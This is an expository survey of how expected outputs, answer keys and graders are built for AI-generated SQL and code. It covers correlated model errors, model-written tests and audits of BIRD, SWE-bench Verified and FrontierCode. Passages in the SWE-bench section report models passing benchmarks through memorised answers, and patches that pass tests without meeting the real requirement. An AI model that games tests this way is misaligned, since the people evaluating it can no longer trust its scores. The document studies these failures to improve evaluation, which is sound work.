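A related method, *N-version programming*, runs several programs side by side in everyday use and takes the majority's output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe safety-critical systems that used pairs of programs. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red whenever the two programs disagreed, which is safe even if nobody knows which program is at fault. Similarly, if the shop's two queries disagreed, it could withhold the revenue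 figure until someone had looked at both.

Some engineers went further and argued that if two programs agree, a tester can assume the output is right. This would allow enormous numbers of tests without anyone working out the answers, but it requires the programs to fail independently. Suppose each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures are independent, at least two programs fail together on about three inputs in a million (roughly 3p², where p is each program's failure rate). If all three fail on the same inputs, the majority is wrong on one input in 1,000, the same rate as a single program.

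Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 students at two universities, who each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the outputs with those of a program they had already tested extensively. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the least reliable was right on 99% of the inputs.

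Their failures overlapped far more than expected by chance. At least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 127 if failures had been independent, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together twice. Having programmers at different universities didn't prevent shared faults, since those that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Several others missed one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line.

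Knight and Leveson thought some parts of the problem might be harder, leading different people to make the same mistakes there. They didn't blame the specification, which other researchers had already used and which they had revised to remove ambiguities. The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Later studies found lower error rates but, as Shape of Code notes, still found that different programmers' mistakes were correlated.

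### The same experiment with coding agents

AI systems can now produce 27 programs for much less than it costs to hire 27 programmers. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are language models connected to tools for writing and running code. The study used the 1986 specification, 23 models in five agent systems, and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations of model and language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests.

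On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost on a line, that circle is huge, even though a much smaller one would contain them. Programs in all three languages and from several companies' models made this mistake.

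Some of the other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which doesn't say whether to measure an angle directly or through its complement. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different results near a threshold when the comparison has limited precision. A program that used one method counted as wrong because the researchers' reference program used the other.

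Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for majority votes among three. Ron and colleagues take this as strong support for N-version programming with agents. However, one program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures, so much of the improvement comes from outvoting it. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. The rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419. Voting therefore removed mistakes that only one program made, but it prevented almost none of the failures when two programs in a group shared the common mistake.

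### Why models agree when they are wrong

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they may pick up the same misconceptions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a separate dataset with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

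Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The mistakes that better models still make are therefore harder to find by comparing models' answers. The study also found that a model used to grade others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one.

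Majority voting can be unreliable when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes did not reliably identify which one.

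Wrong answers are more likely to coincide on multiple-choice questions than in programming, because a program can be wrong in countless ways. A request with underdetermined intent resembles a multiple-choice question in that it often has only two or three plausible readings. Ten models that write a query for "total revenue" may all include pending orders because they usually interpret the phrase that way. Their agreement is evidence that the reading is common, not that this shop's owner meant it. Even models with entirely separate training data would have received the same incomplete request.

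### When a language model writes the test

A language model can also write the tests, including the expected outputs. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, write complete tests from the task descriptions in standard benchmarks. On six benchmarks, between 80% and 91% of the incorrect tests were wrong because of the expected output, and the rest because of an invalid input.

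The list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] is a valid test input for any program that removes duplicates, but writing the expected output requires the model to interpret "removing duplicates" and then apply that interpretation correctly.

Huang and colleagues try to correct the expected outputs in two steps. First, four copies of a model review them in different roles. For example, one looks at the exact wording and another at unusual inputs. A model then writes its own program from the description, runs the tests on it and revises any tests that fail. With GPT-4.1-mini on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, 58% of the resulting expected outputs were correct, compared with 46% for an earlier method that relied on discussion alone. With a much smaller model on HumanEval, 63% were correct, compared with 28% when the model was asked directly.

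These models are well behind current ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a model can do today. Running the program exposes calculation errors but can miss misreadings of the description, because the program and the tests both come from that description. Better models don't automatically remove this limitation. If the model misreads the description the same way both times, the program and the tests agree. If it misreads the description only when writing the program, it may change a correct test to match the program.

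In *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, a review of 178 publications, Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap. Many systems repair a generated test until it compiles and runs, but determining whether its expected result is correct remains an open problem. They list ambiguous specifications among the causes of wrong expected results.

### Where the verdict gets its authority

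Two tests with the same line of code can deserve different amounts of trust, depending on where the expected value came from. Suppose a test checks that a query returns $48,210. If an accountant calculated that figure from the invoices, a failure is a good reason to suspect the query, but if a model guessed it, the guess could be wrong instead.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) classifies oracles by their source of authority, meaning what a person would cite to defend the oracle's verdict. It reviews 83 studies in which a language model writes an oracle or acts as one, and assigns each study a main source. The table gives the number of studies for each source and applies each source to a revenue query that wrongly includes pending orders.

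| Source of authority | Studies | Would it catch the pending orders? |
|---|---|---|
| Written description of the intended behaviour | 35 | Yes, if the description covers them |
| The current code or its existing tests | 17 | No, unless an existing test already excludes them |
| The model's own knowledge | 17 | Only if the model assumes that revenue excludes them |
| Criteria supplied by a person | 7 | Yes, if the person thinks of them |
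| A separate implementation | 5 | Only if that implementation excludes them |
| An earlier version of the program | 2 | Only if the earlier version excluded them |
| General signs of failure, such as a crash | 0 | No |

In 42 of the studies, the oracle works without a specification. It can therefore be used on the many programs that have none, but there is less to appeal to when someone disputes the result. Mughal and Bilal stress the difference between what a verdict is based on and how a system computes it. Saying that a language model judged an output describes only the procedure, since the model may have compared the output with a company's written rules or relied on what it learned in training.

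Their ranking of the sources rests on a conceptual argument rather than measured error rates, and a bad specification can be less reliable than a well-tested program. The studies provide limited evidence on this because they more often check whether a generated oracle resembles a known one than whether it catches faults deliberately placed in the code. Resemblance is useful only if the known oracle is right, and benchmark tests also contain mistakes.

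### Tests from the code and tests from the requirement

The simplest way to generate an expected output is to run the program and record what it returns. Programmers call this a *regression test*, and widely used tools such as EvoSuite produce them automatically. Because the expected output comes only from the code, the test can confirm that the code still behaves as it did, but not that this behavior was correct. If the revenue query returns $48,210 for a saved copy of the database, that figure becomes the expected output. The test will catch a later edit that breaks a join. But if the query wrongly includes pending orders, the test passes until someone corrects the query, and then it fails.

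A language model that reads code can predict a result that differs from what the code produces. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025) took 36 real bugs from Java projects, each with a test that exposes the bug. They removed the expected result from each test and asked two older models, StarCoder and a version of GPT-4o, to supply it. They didn't tell the models that the code was faulty. An answer counted as correct if the completed test failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code.

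Given only the rest of the test, the models succeeded 41% of the time. Adding the faulty method made almost no difference (40%), but adding its whole class raised the success rate to 54%. The tests written with the whole class failed on the faulty code 71% of the time but passed on the repaired code only 58% of the time, so some of them also rejected correct behaviour.

Code often comes with clues to its purpose. In one example from Bodicoat and colleagues, a method should make an independent copy of a list of permitted web-page elements, but changes to the original still affect the copy. The comment above the method includes the term "deep copy", which means an independent copy. A model that relies on this comment is using a small written requirement. A generated revenue query with no comments would contain far fewer clues.

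In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) compared the faulty and repaired versions of the code for ten real bugs in a Java library. For each bug, they wrote a requirement in ordinary language describing the intended behaviour, and their own oracle for it. Five language models then received the requirement and details such as the method's name and return type, but not the code, and each wrote an oracle in Java. The researchers ran the models' oracles on a set of test cases and compared the verdicts with both their own oracle and the library's actual behaviour.

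The best model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the researchers' oracle on 89% of the cases and with the library on 86%. Four of the five models agreed more often with the requirement than with the code, which is desirable because an oracle should be able to contradict the code. But the differences were only about two to three percentage points, and ten bugs from one library are too few to show that the pattern is general. Results also varied widely between bugs. Every model scored perfectly on a time-zone lookup, and all struggled with a rule that selects a number type by counting digits.

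Ma and Eisty found no clear link between how ambiguous ChatGPT rated a requirement and how accurate the models' oracles were, but the study included too few bugs to show that ambiguity is harmless. The researchers had also seen each repair before they wrote the requirement, so they knew which behaviour to describe. By contrast, the shop owner who types "total revenue" may not have thought about pending orders.

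If a request for a shop's revenue doesn't say whether to count pending orders, a test derived from that request can't settle the question. A model that writes both the query and the test will probably make the same assumption about pending orders in each, so the test will pass. Testing the query on a database containing only one pending $20 order would expose the assumption, but someone who knows what the shop means by revenue has to say whether the total should be $20 or zero.

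## How reliable are the answer keys used to score generated queries and code?

Benchmarks handle unclear requests with one answer chosen in advance, such as a gold query that uses a particular definition of "total revenue". Researchers then rank systems by how often their output matches these answers, so a mistake in the answer key can change which system looks best.

### How execution accuracy works

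The usual score for generated SQL is *execution accuracy*. The evaluator runs the generated query P and the gold query Q on a test database D and compares the two results. As BIRD applies it:

EX(P, Q, D) = 1 if P(D) and Q(D) contain the same set of rows, and 0 otherwise

Execution accuracy over n questions is the average of these values, (1/n) × Σ EX(Pᵢ, Qᵢ, Dᵢ).

Comparing a generated query's result with the gold query's can pass a wrong query or fail an acceptable one. Suppose the gold query for total revenue counts only completed orders, while a generated query also counts pending ones. If the test database happens to contain no pending orders, the totals match and the generated query passes by luck. If the database does contain some, the same query fails. When the question didn't say whether pending orders count, that failure penalises a defensible reading. A faulty gold query can cause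 both kinds of error, because it fails correct queries and passes those that repeat its mistake.

### Searching for lucky matches

Klopfenstein and colleagues built SpotIt to find queries that had passed by luck. They collected ten leading systems' queries for 1,533 questions in BIRD's public development set. For each query that passed BIRD's own test, SpotIt used an extended version of VeriEQL to search for a counterexample, meaning a database with up to five rows per table on which the query and BIRD's reference query return different results. It confirmed each counterexample by running both queries on it. A query kept its pass if SpotIt found no counterexample, ran out of time or didn't support the SQL involved. In a second round, called cross-checking, the researchers tried the counterexamples found for one system on the other systems' answers to the same question.

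| System | BIRD's test | SpotIt | With cross-checking | Rank under each, in that order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-32B | 71.32% | 58.80% | 57.82% | 1 → 3 → 4 |
| GENA-2 | 70.53% | 59.84% | 59.13% | 2 → 1 → 1 |
| ALPHA | 69.36% | 55.87% | 55.02% | 3 → 6 → 6 |
| GENA-1 | 69.23% | 59.45% | 59.00% | 4 → 2 → 2 |
| CSC-7B | 69.17% | 58.54% | 57.95% | 5 → 4 → 3 |
| RSL | 67.67% | 56.58% | 55.80% | 6 → 5 → 5 |
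| OMNI-MAJ | 66.88% | 54.69% | 54.04% | 7 → 7 → 7 |
| GSR | 66.49% | 54.56% | 53.72% | 8 → 8 → 8 |
| CHESS | 63.62% | 52.87% | 52.35% | 9 → 9 → 9 |
| SLM | 63.43% | 51.37% | 50.98% | 10 → 10 → 10 |

SpotIt lowered the scores by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and by 10.2 to 14.3 with cross-checking. The top five systems had been within about two points of each other, so modest differences in how far their scores fell were enough to reorder them, while the bottom four kept their places.

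A lower score here means more disagreement with the gold queries, not necessarily more mistakes. CSC-32B had 207 queries that passed BIRD's test but differed from the gold query on some other database. When the researchers examined 50 of its counterexamples by hand, the generated query was wrong in 26% of cases, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the gold query was at fault in the remaining 64%. If the sample is typical, only about 54 of the 207 were wrong queries that had passed by luck, which would justify lowering CSC-32B's score by about 3.5 points instead of 13.5. A sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that SpotIt mostly found errors in the answer key. The new ranking isn't necessarily more accurate than the old one.

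One of the ambiguous questions asks how many male patients had tests between 1995 and 1997, were diagnosed with Behçet's disease and did not stay in hospital. The gold query uses `COUNT(id)` after joining patients to their examinations, so it counts a patient with two matching examinations twice. The generated query uses `COUNT(DISTINCT id)`, which counts that patient once. Both return 2 on BIRD's database. Klopfenstein and colleagues consider either query reasonable, since a hospital might want to know its workload or its number of patients. But the words "how many male patients" seem to fit the generated query better, and another reviewer might have called the gold query wrong.

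On 36 questions, all ten systems passed BIRD's test with queries that differed from the gold query. Manual inspection found that the gold query was at fault in 31 of these cases, the question was ambiguous in three, and the generated queries were at fault in two.

On another 294 questions, CSC-32B and at least eight of the other nine systems failed BIRD's ordinary test. Klopfenstein and colleagues suggest that if the gold queries for these questions are also wrong, even a perfect system might not score much above 80%. This is less certain, because they didn't inspect the questions, and models often make the same mistakes.

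SpotIt also found lucky matches on Spider 2.0, a newer benchmark with more complex queries. GPT-5's accuracy on 135 questions fell from 42.2% to 36.3%, although SpotIt could analyse only about half of the query pairs.

### Auditing the gold queries

SpotIt finds faulty gold queries only when a generated query disagrees with them. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) checked the answer keys directly for 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection from BIRD's development set, and the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow that had public gold queries. An AI agent investigated each question by running queries on its database, then wrote a report on any problems. Two researchers independently checked every example the agent flagged, and the whole team discussed disagreements. The team also looked for similar errors elsewhere and added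 errors from an earlier audit of BIRD by the company Arcwise.

They found errors in 263 of the BIRD examples (52.8%) and 76 of the Spider examples (62.8%), and sorted the errors into four types. An example can have more than one type of error.

| Type of error | Example | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the wording of the question | The question excludes the end points of a range, but `BETWEEN` includes them | 77 | 37 |
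| The query misuses the data or the table structure | A query about schools also counts school districts | 152 | 44 |
| The annotator got a fact about the subject wrong | The annotator treats "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, leaving out kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |

The error about schools came from the database's documentation, where annotators had labelled the `rtype` column "unuseful". The column distinguishes schools from districts, but several gold queries ignore it because of that label, so a system that applied this distinction could lose marks. In seven Spider questions, a query must strip quotation marks from its output to pass, but the questions don't mention this.

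In the headline rates, an example counts as faulty if any part of it is, including the question or the supplied background facts, so the rates don't mean that more than half of the gold queries are wrong. Jin and Zhu examined a version of Spider that predates its maintainers' October 2025 update to the gold queries.

To see how much the errors mattered, Jin and Zhu took 100 random examples from BIRD's development set and corrected 48. They revised 41 gold queries and 19 questions, and in six cases changed the database so that wrong queries no longer passed by luck. They then ran 16 publicly available systems on the original and corrected versions. Systems moved five places on average. CHESS rose from seventh place to joint first, with its score increasing from 62% to 81%, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second place to eleventh.

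The researchers compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking on the 100 original questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample was reasonably typical. Its correlation with the ranking on the corrected questions was only 0.32. This figure is imprecise because there were only 16 systems, and by a standard approximation the true value could be between slightly below zero and about 0.7. Even if it were 0.7, the ranking on the original questions would be a poor basis for choosing between systems that rank close together.

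Five of CHESS's gains came from counts where the annotator had left out `DISTINCT` and CHESS had lost marks for including it. Jin and Zhu treat this as an error in the gold query, whereas Klopfenstein and colleagues treat the same difference in the Behçet question as an ambiguity. An audit's error rate therefore depends partly on how readily the auditors accept a second reading of a question.

### What corrected data changed

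The same research group later released two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev. Arcwise-Plat-Full corrects the questions, the background facts and the gold queries. Arcwise-Plat-SQL corrects only the gold queries and leaves the questions ambiguous, as a user might. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) reports that the full version changes 26.5% of the gold queries and the SQL-only version changes 16.1%. These figures indicate better than the 52.8% how often the SQL itself needed repair.

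Errors in a benchmark's training questions can also teach models to repeat the annotators' mistakes. Zhu and Choi had SQL experts review about 2,500 of BIRD's training questions, and the experts corrected something in 61% of them. The researchers then trained a model on the reviewed questions by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It scored 11% to 16% higher on the corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev than a model trained on BIRD's original training data.

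Rewarding the model for matching the gold query's result on one database had the same weakness as execution accuracy, and Zhu and Choi measured an average false-positive rate of 32.8%. They therefore added an equivalence check to the reward. They also rewarded the model for using the background facts in each question. The final model, trained from Kimi-K2.6, scored 93.8% on the fully corrected questions and 91.4% on those with corrected SQL only, with one answer per question.

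Zhu and Choi call this human-level because people score about 93% on BIRD, but that figure comes from BIRD's hidden test set, which contains different questions. The group also wrote the correction rules for its training data and helped correct the evaluation data, so the model may have learned some of the group's conventions along with better SQL. Still, a score above 90% would have been hard to interpret on the original questions, where a correct query could easily be marked wrong.

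### Using a model as the judge

A company with its own database has no public benchmark for it. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, examined one company's system for building its own benchmark. The system generates questions about a table of 604,146 telecom customers and has several models write SQL for each. A final model judges whether the chosen query answers the question, based on the query, the table structure and the first ten rows of the result. The judge's decisions affect an internal tool with about 30 daily users and the data used to train the company's models.

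Before the audit, nobody had measured how often the judge agreed with people. Liu and colleagues did so with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The original judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, had a kappa of 0.04 on 234 questions drawn mostly from those it had flagged, and 0.42 on a random sample of 200. In the first group, it rejected 148 (77.1%) of the 192 queries that people considered correct.

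About two thirds of those false alarms had one cause. A column of income grades legitimately contained E, z and blank values, but the judge treated only A to D as valid and rejected queries that returned anything else. None of the questions required excluding those values. A developer who trusted the judge would have changed correct queries so that they dropped customers who belonged in the results.

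Hiding the result rows from the judge raised kappa on the contested questions to 0.37, but the judge then missed 60% of the bad queries. Replacing the judge with Claude Opus 4.7 worked better, reaching a kappa of 0.71 on the contested questions and 0.93 on the random sample. Qwen3.6-27B, which the company could run itself at about 1/300 of the cost per query, did about as well, with 0.72 and 0.94.

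The company now uses Qwen for routine work. For important decisions, it consults three strong judges and sends the question to a person if they disagree. The three judges agreed on 89.7% of the contested questions, and kappa on the questions where they agreed was 0.79. Much of that improvement comes from leaving out the hardest cases, since a majority vote on all the questions reached only 0.73.

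Liu and colleagues also used four model judges to audit 106 of BIRD's finance questions. Together, the judges flagged 65 gold queries. The researchers reviewed these and found 27 errors, 16 ambiguous questions and 22 false alarms. One gold query looked up a date in August 1997 when the question asked about September 1998, and another returned the youngest person instead of the oldest. An independent annotator confirmed 23 of the 27 errors, which puts the share of faulty gold queries at 22% to 25%. This is close to the 26.5% that needed correction in the fully corrected set of BIRD questions. Models can therefore help find mistakes in an answer key, but someone still has to check their warnings, since about a third of them were false in this audit.

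### When tests are the answer key

For larger programs, the answer key is usually a set of tests. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task is an *issue*, a bug report or feature request that the project's developers have since resolved. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The patch succeeds if it passes the tests that came with the developers' own fix, which are hidden from the model, and breaks nothing that worked before.

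In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 whose tests seemed fair. This subset, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model couldn't solve reliably, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

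In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required details a correct solution doesn't need. In one task, a tool that draws diagrams of code had to be changed to show the types of variables. The developers added a function called `get_annotation` to do this, and the tests import that function by name. A patch that displays the types correctly but gives the function another name fails before any test has run.

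In a further 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the issue didn't mention. The original fix for a mathematical function in the SymPy library had resolved three issues, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but still failed the tests.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, which are the most likely to have flawed tests. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. A model that solved every task except these would score only about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Most of the remaining room for improvement therefore lay in tasks with faulty tests.

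Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered nearly impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. On an unfair test, a model that has memorised the answer has an advantage over one that can only solve the problem as described.

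OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Human reviewers found tests weak enough to pass an incomplete fix in 9.4% of the tasks, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review found them in 4.1%. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 70% of the tasks are sound, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memorization.

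### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Maintainers of an open-source project review proposed changes and decide which to *merge* into the main code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

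They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The adjusted scores were still an average of 24 percentage points lower than the models' scores on the automated tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

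Some of the rejected patches broke other code or failed to fix the issue, which means the tests were too weak. Others worked but were needlessly long or ignored the project's conventions. These would count as correct under most definitions based on program behaviour, and might have satisfied a user who only wanted the bug fixed.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after a maintainer's comments. The models are also well behind current ones, and the original human fixes were small, averaging about 17 changed lines.

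The reviewers found little sign that the tests were rejecting good patches. Among the failing patches for 27 issues, they found an acceptable one for only a single issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for o3. Even when a test is faulty, a maintainer can also reject the patch for an unrelated reason.

### Grading for mergeability

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to score patches against maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, for which more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria and decided which were *blockers*, meaning that failing them would prevent a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero.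 Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

Tests check whether the patch works, and the grader also checks its size and whether it changes unrelated files. If the model has written its own tests, the grader runs them on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes before the fix can't detect the problem. Another language model assesses qualities such as readability. A language model can also adapt the reference tests to fit the patch before the grader runs them, so that it doesn't reject a patch over the name of a function.

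In one task, a C++ project must send all its warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output can't detect the difference. But if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its messages, only the first line of each warning will go to the new destination, a problem the maintainer treated as a blocker.

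FrontierCode's task descriptions are deliberately short, about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, and models have to work out some requirements from the surrounding code. OpenAI and Lu and colleagues both accept that some intent can go unstated. Although the flaw that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified may look similar, in its later audit OpenAI objects only to hidden requirements that a model could not reasonably infer. Lu and colleagues likewise say that a test shouldn't demand behaviour found in neither the instructions nor the code. It is hard to decide what a competent contributor ought to have noticed, and on FrontierCode that decision is largely made by the maintainer who wrote the task.

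Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the latest version, was published on 27 October and is harder than version 1.1. It draws on more projects and adds tasks such as security fixes and performance improvements. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, and its criteria put more weight on thoroughness. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in Cognition's comparison, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder 1.0, which had all scored between 47% and 48% on version 1.1, fell to 28.6%, 26.3% and 24.3%. These scores are weighted, so they aren't the percentage of patches that maintainers would merge.

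Cognition also competes on its own benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) announced a coding model that scored 50.0% on version 1.1, close to the best models' scores, and was much cheaper to run. It scored 23.9% on version 2.0, the largest fall among the six models in Cognition's comparison, so the new version evidently doesn't favour the company's model. The fall also suggests that version 1.1 didn't show large differences between models, but task size and grading standards changed too, so the cause is hard to identify.

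Outsiders can't easily check these results. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them. This guards against the memorisation that OpenAI found, but it also prevents other researchers from auditing the criteria as Jin and Zhu audited BIRD. Epoch AI labels *FrontierCode 1.1* "Not enough info" in its benchmark directory. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on other leading benchmarks, but that figure comes from Cognition's own analysis.

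Maintainers may disagree with each other, which adds to the difficulty created by private tasks. METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had previously accepted. The artificial setting probably explains some of these rejections, since the reviewers were looking at old issues without their usual automated checks. They also rated most of the rejected patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. FrontierCode avoids variation between reviews by fixing the criteria in advance, and several people review each task. But Lu and colleagues don't report how often a second maintainer of the same project, working independently, would choose the same blockers.

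## In what ways can a request leave the answer open?

Jin and Zhu counted ambiguous BIRD questions as a single type of error, but questions can be ambiguous in different ways. A word may have two senses, two columns may fit the same phrase, or the user may have left out a fact that only they know. Several research groups have tried to classify these problems, usually by building benchmarks that deliberately include them.

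*Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (Bhaskar, Tomar et al., 2023) introduces AmbiQT, a set of over 3,000 questions with two valid queries each, made by altering existing databases. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) pairs 846 generated databases with human-written questions that stay ambiguous even when the reader can see the data. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu et al., 2025) removes details from clear requests, so a system must recover them from a simulated user or from documentation. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala et al., 2026) also includes questions that no query can answer.

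### A working classification

The table combines their categories. Most of the requests are theirs, and the SQL fragments show how two readings would differ.

| What is open | Request | Two possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| The sense of a word | "Show bills" | `FROM invoices` or `FROM legislation` |
| Grammatical scope | "What activities does each gym offer?" | Every gym's own list, or only the activities all gyms share |
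| What a phrase attaches to | "Get orders for customers from 2020" | Filter on the order date, or on the date the customer joined |
| The boundary of a vague term | "Find elderly people" | `age > 80` or `age >= 65` |
| The column | "List the emails of the students" | `personal_email` or `institutional_email` |
| A fact only the user has | "List the students in my department" | `department = 'engineering'` or `department = 'history'` |
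| An implementation detail | "Show the average score" | `AVG(score)` or `ROUND(AVG(score), 2)` |

Scope ambiguity can produce very different queries. If each row of a table pairs a gym with a class, the two readings of the gym question are:

`SELECT gym, class FROM gym_classes;`

`SELECT class FROM gym_classes GROUP BY class HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT gym) = (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM gyms);`

If yoga is the only class that every gym offers, the shorter query lists everything and the longer one returns just "yoga".

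The design of a database can make a plain question ambiguous. The AmbiQT benchmark includes questions where columns or tables have similar names, where a join may or may not be necessary, and where the database already stores a total. For example, a state's "total rice production" could be a stored figure or a sum that the query has to calculate. Bhaskar and colleagues found that models tended to add up rows whenever a question contained the word "total".

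Seemingly minor implementation details can change a query's results. In a query that counts users by region, `COUNT(region)` reports zero for users whose region is missing, while `COUNT(COALESCE(region, 0))` replaces the missing value with 0 and counts them. Huo and colleagues list similar choices about ties, sorting, division by zero and customers with no orders.

A request for a program can also leave the answer open. One HumanEval problem asks for a number to go "between every two consecutive elements" of a list. Without that phrase, the program could put the number at the end. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) altered 750 programming tasks by removing the goal, removing a technical requirement, or replacing a precise term with a vague one.

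### Where the classifications disagree

Saparina and Lapata's AMBROSIA defines a question as ambiguous if it has at least two valid queries that return different results on the given database. Sullutrone and colleagues' ABISS requires only that the queries return different results on some possible database. For example, "total revenue" might or might not include pending orders. If a shop has no pending orders today, both queries return the same total, so the question is clear under AMBROSIA's definition but ambiguous under ABISS's. The ABISS definition suits a query that someone will run again next month, when there may be pending orders.

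AmbiQT fits neither definition neatly. Saparina and Lapata object that some of its databases contain copies of the same table under two names. If `singer` and `performer` hold identical rows, counting the rows in either gives the same answer, and the choice matters only if someone later updates one table but not the other.

Saparina and Lapata also exclude missing values, formatting and extra output columns, because they study ambiguity in language. Huo and colleagues count rounding, missing values and `DISTINCT` as ambiguities that a system should resolve, but their default scorer for analytical queries removes `ROUND` and `DISTINCT` from both queries before comparing the results. A system therefore loses no marks on analytical queries for never asking about rounding or duplicates.

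Researchers disagree most sharply about requests that depend on missing knowledge. Sullutrone and colleagues treat "my department" as ambiguous, since there is one valid query for each department and the user can say which is right. But they treat a request for letter grades as unanswerable if nobody has recorded which marks count as an A. By the same reasoning, that request has one valid query for each possible grading scale. The difference is whether the user can supply the missing fact, and a teacher might well know the scale. Huo and colleagues delete definitions from the documentation in much the same way, but they let the simulated user provide them, so they class such requests as ambiguous.

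ABISS also leaves out requests with one dominant reading. Three language models each write a query for every candidate question without seeing the intended interpretation. If most of them choose the same listed reading, ABISS no longer counts the question as ambiguous. "Remove duplicates" would probably be left out because models usually keep one copy, even though that would give the raffle user the wrong program.

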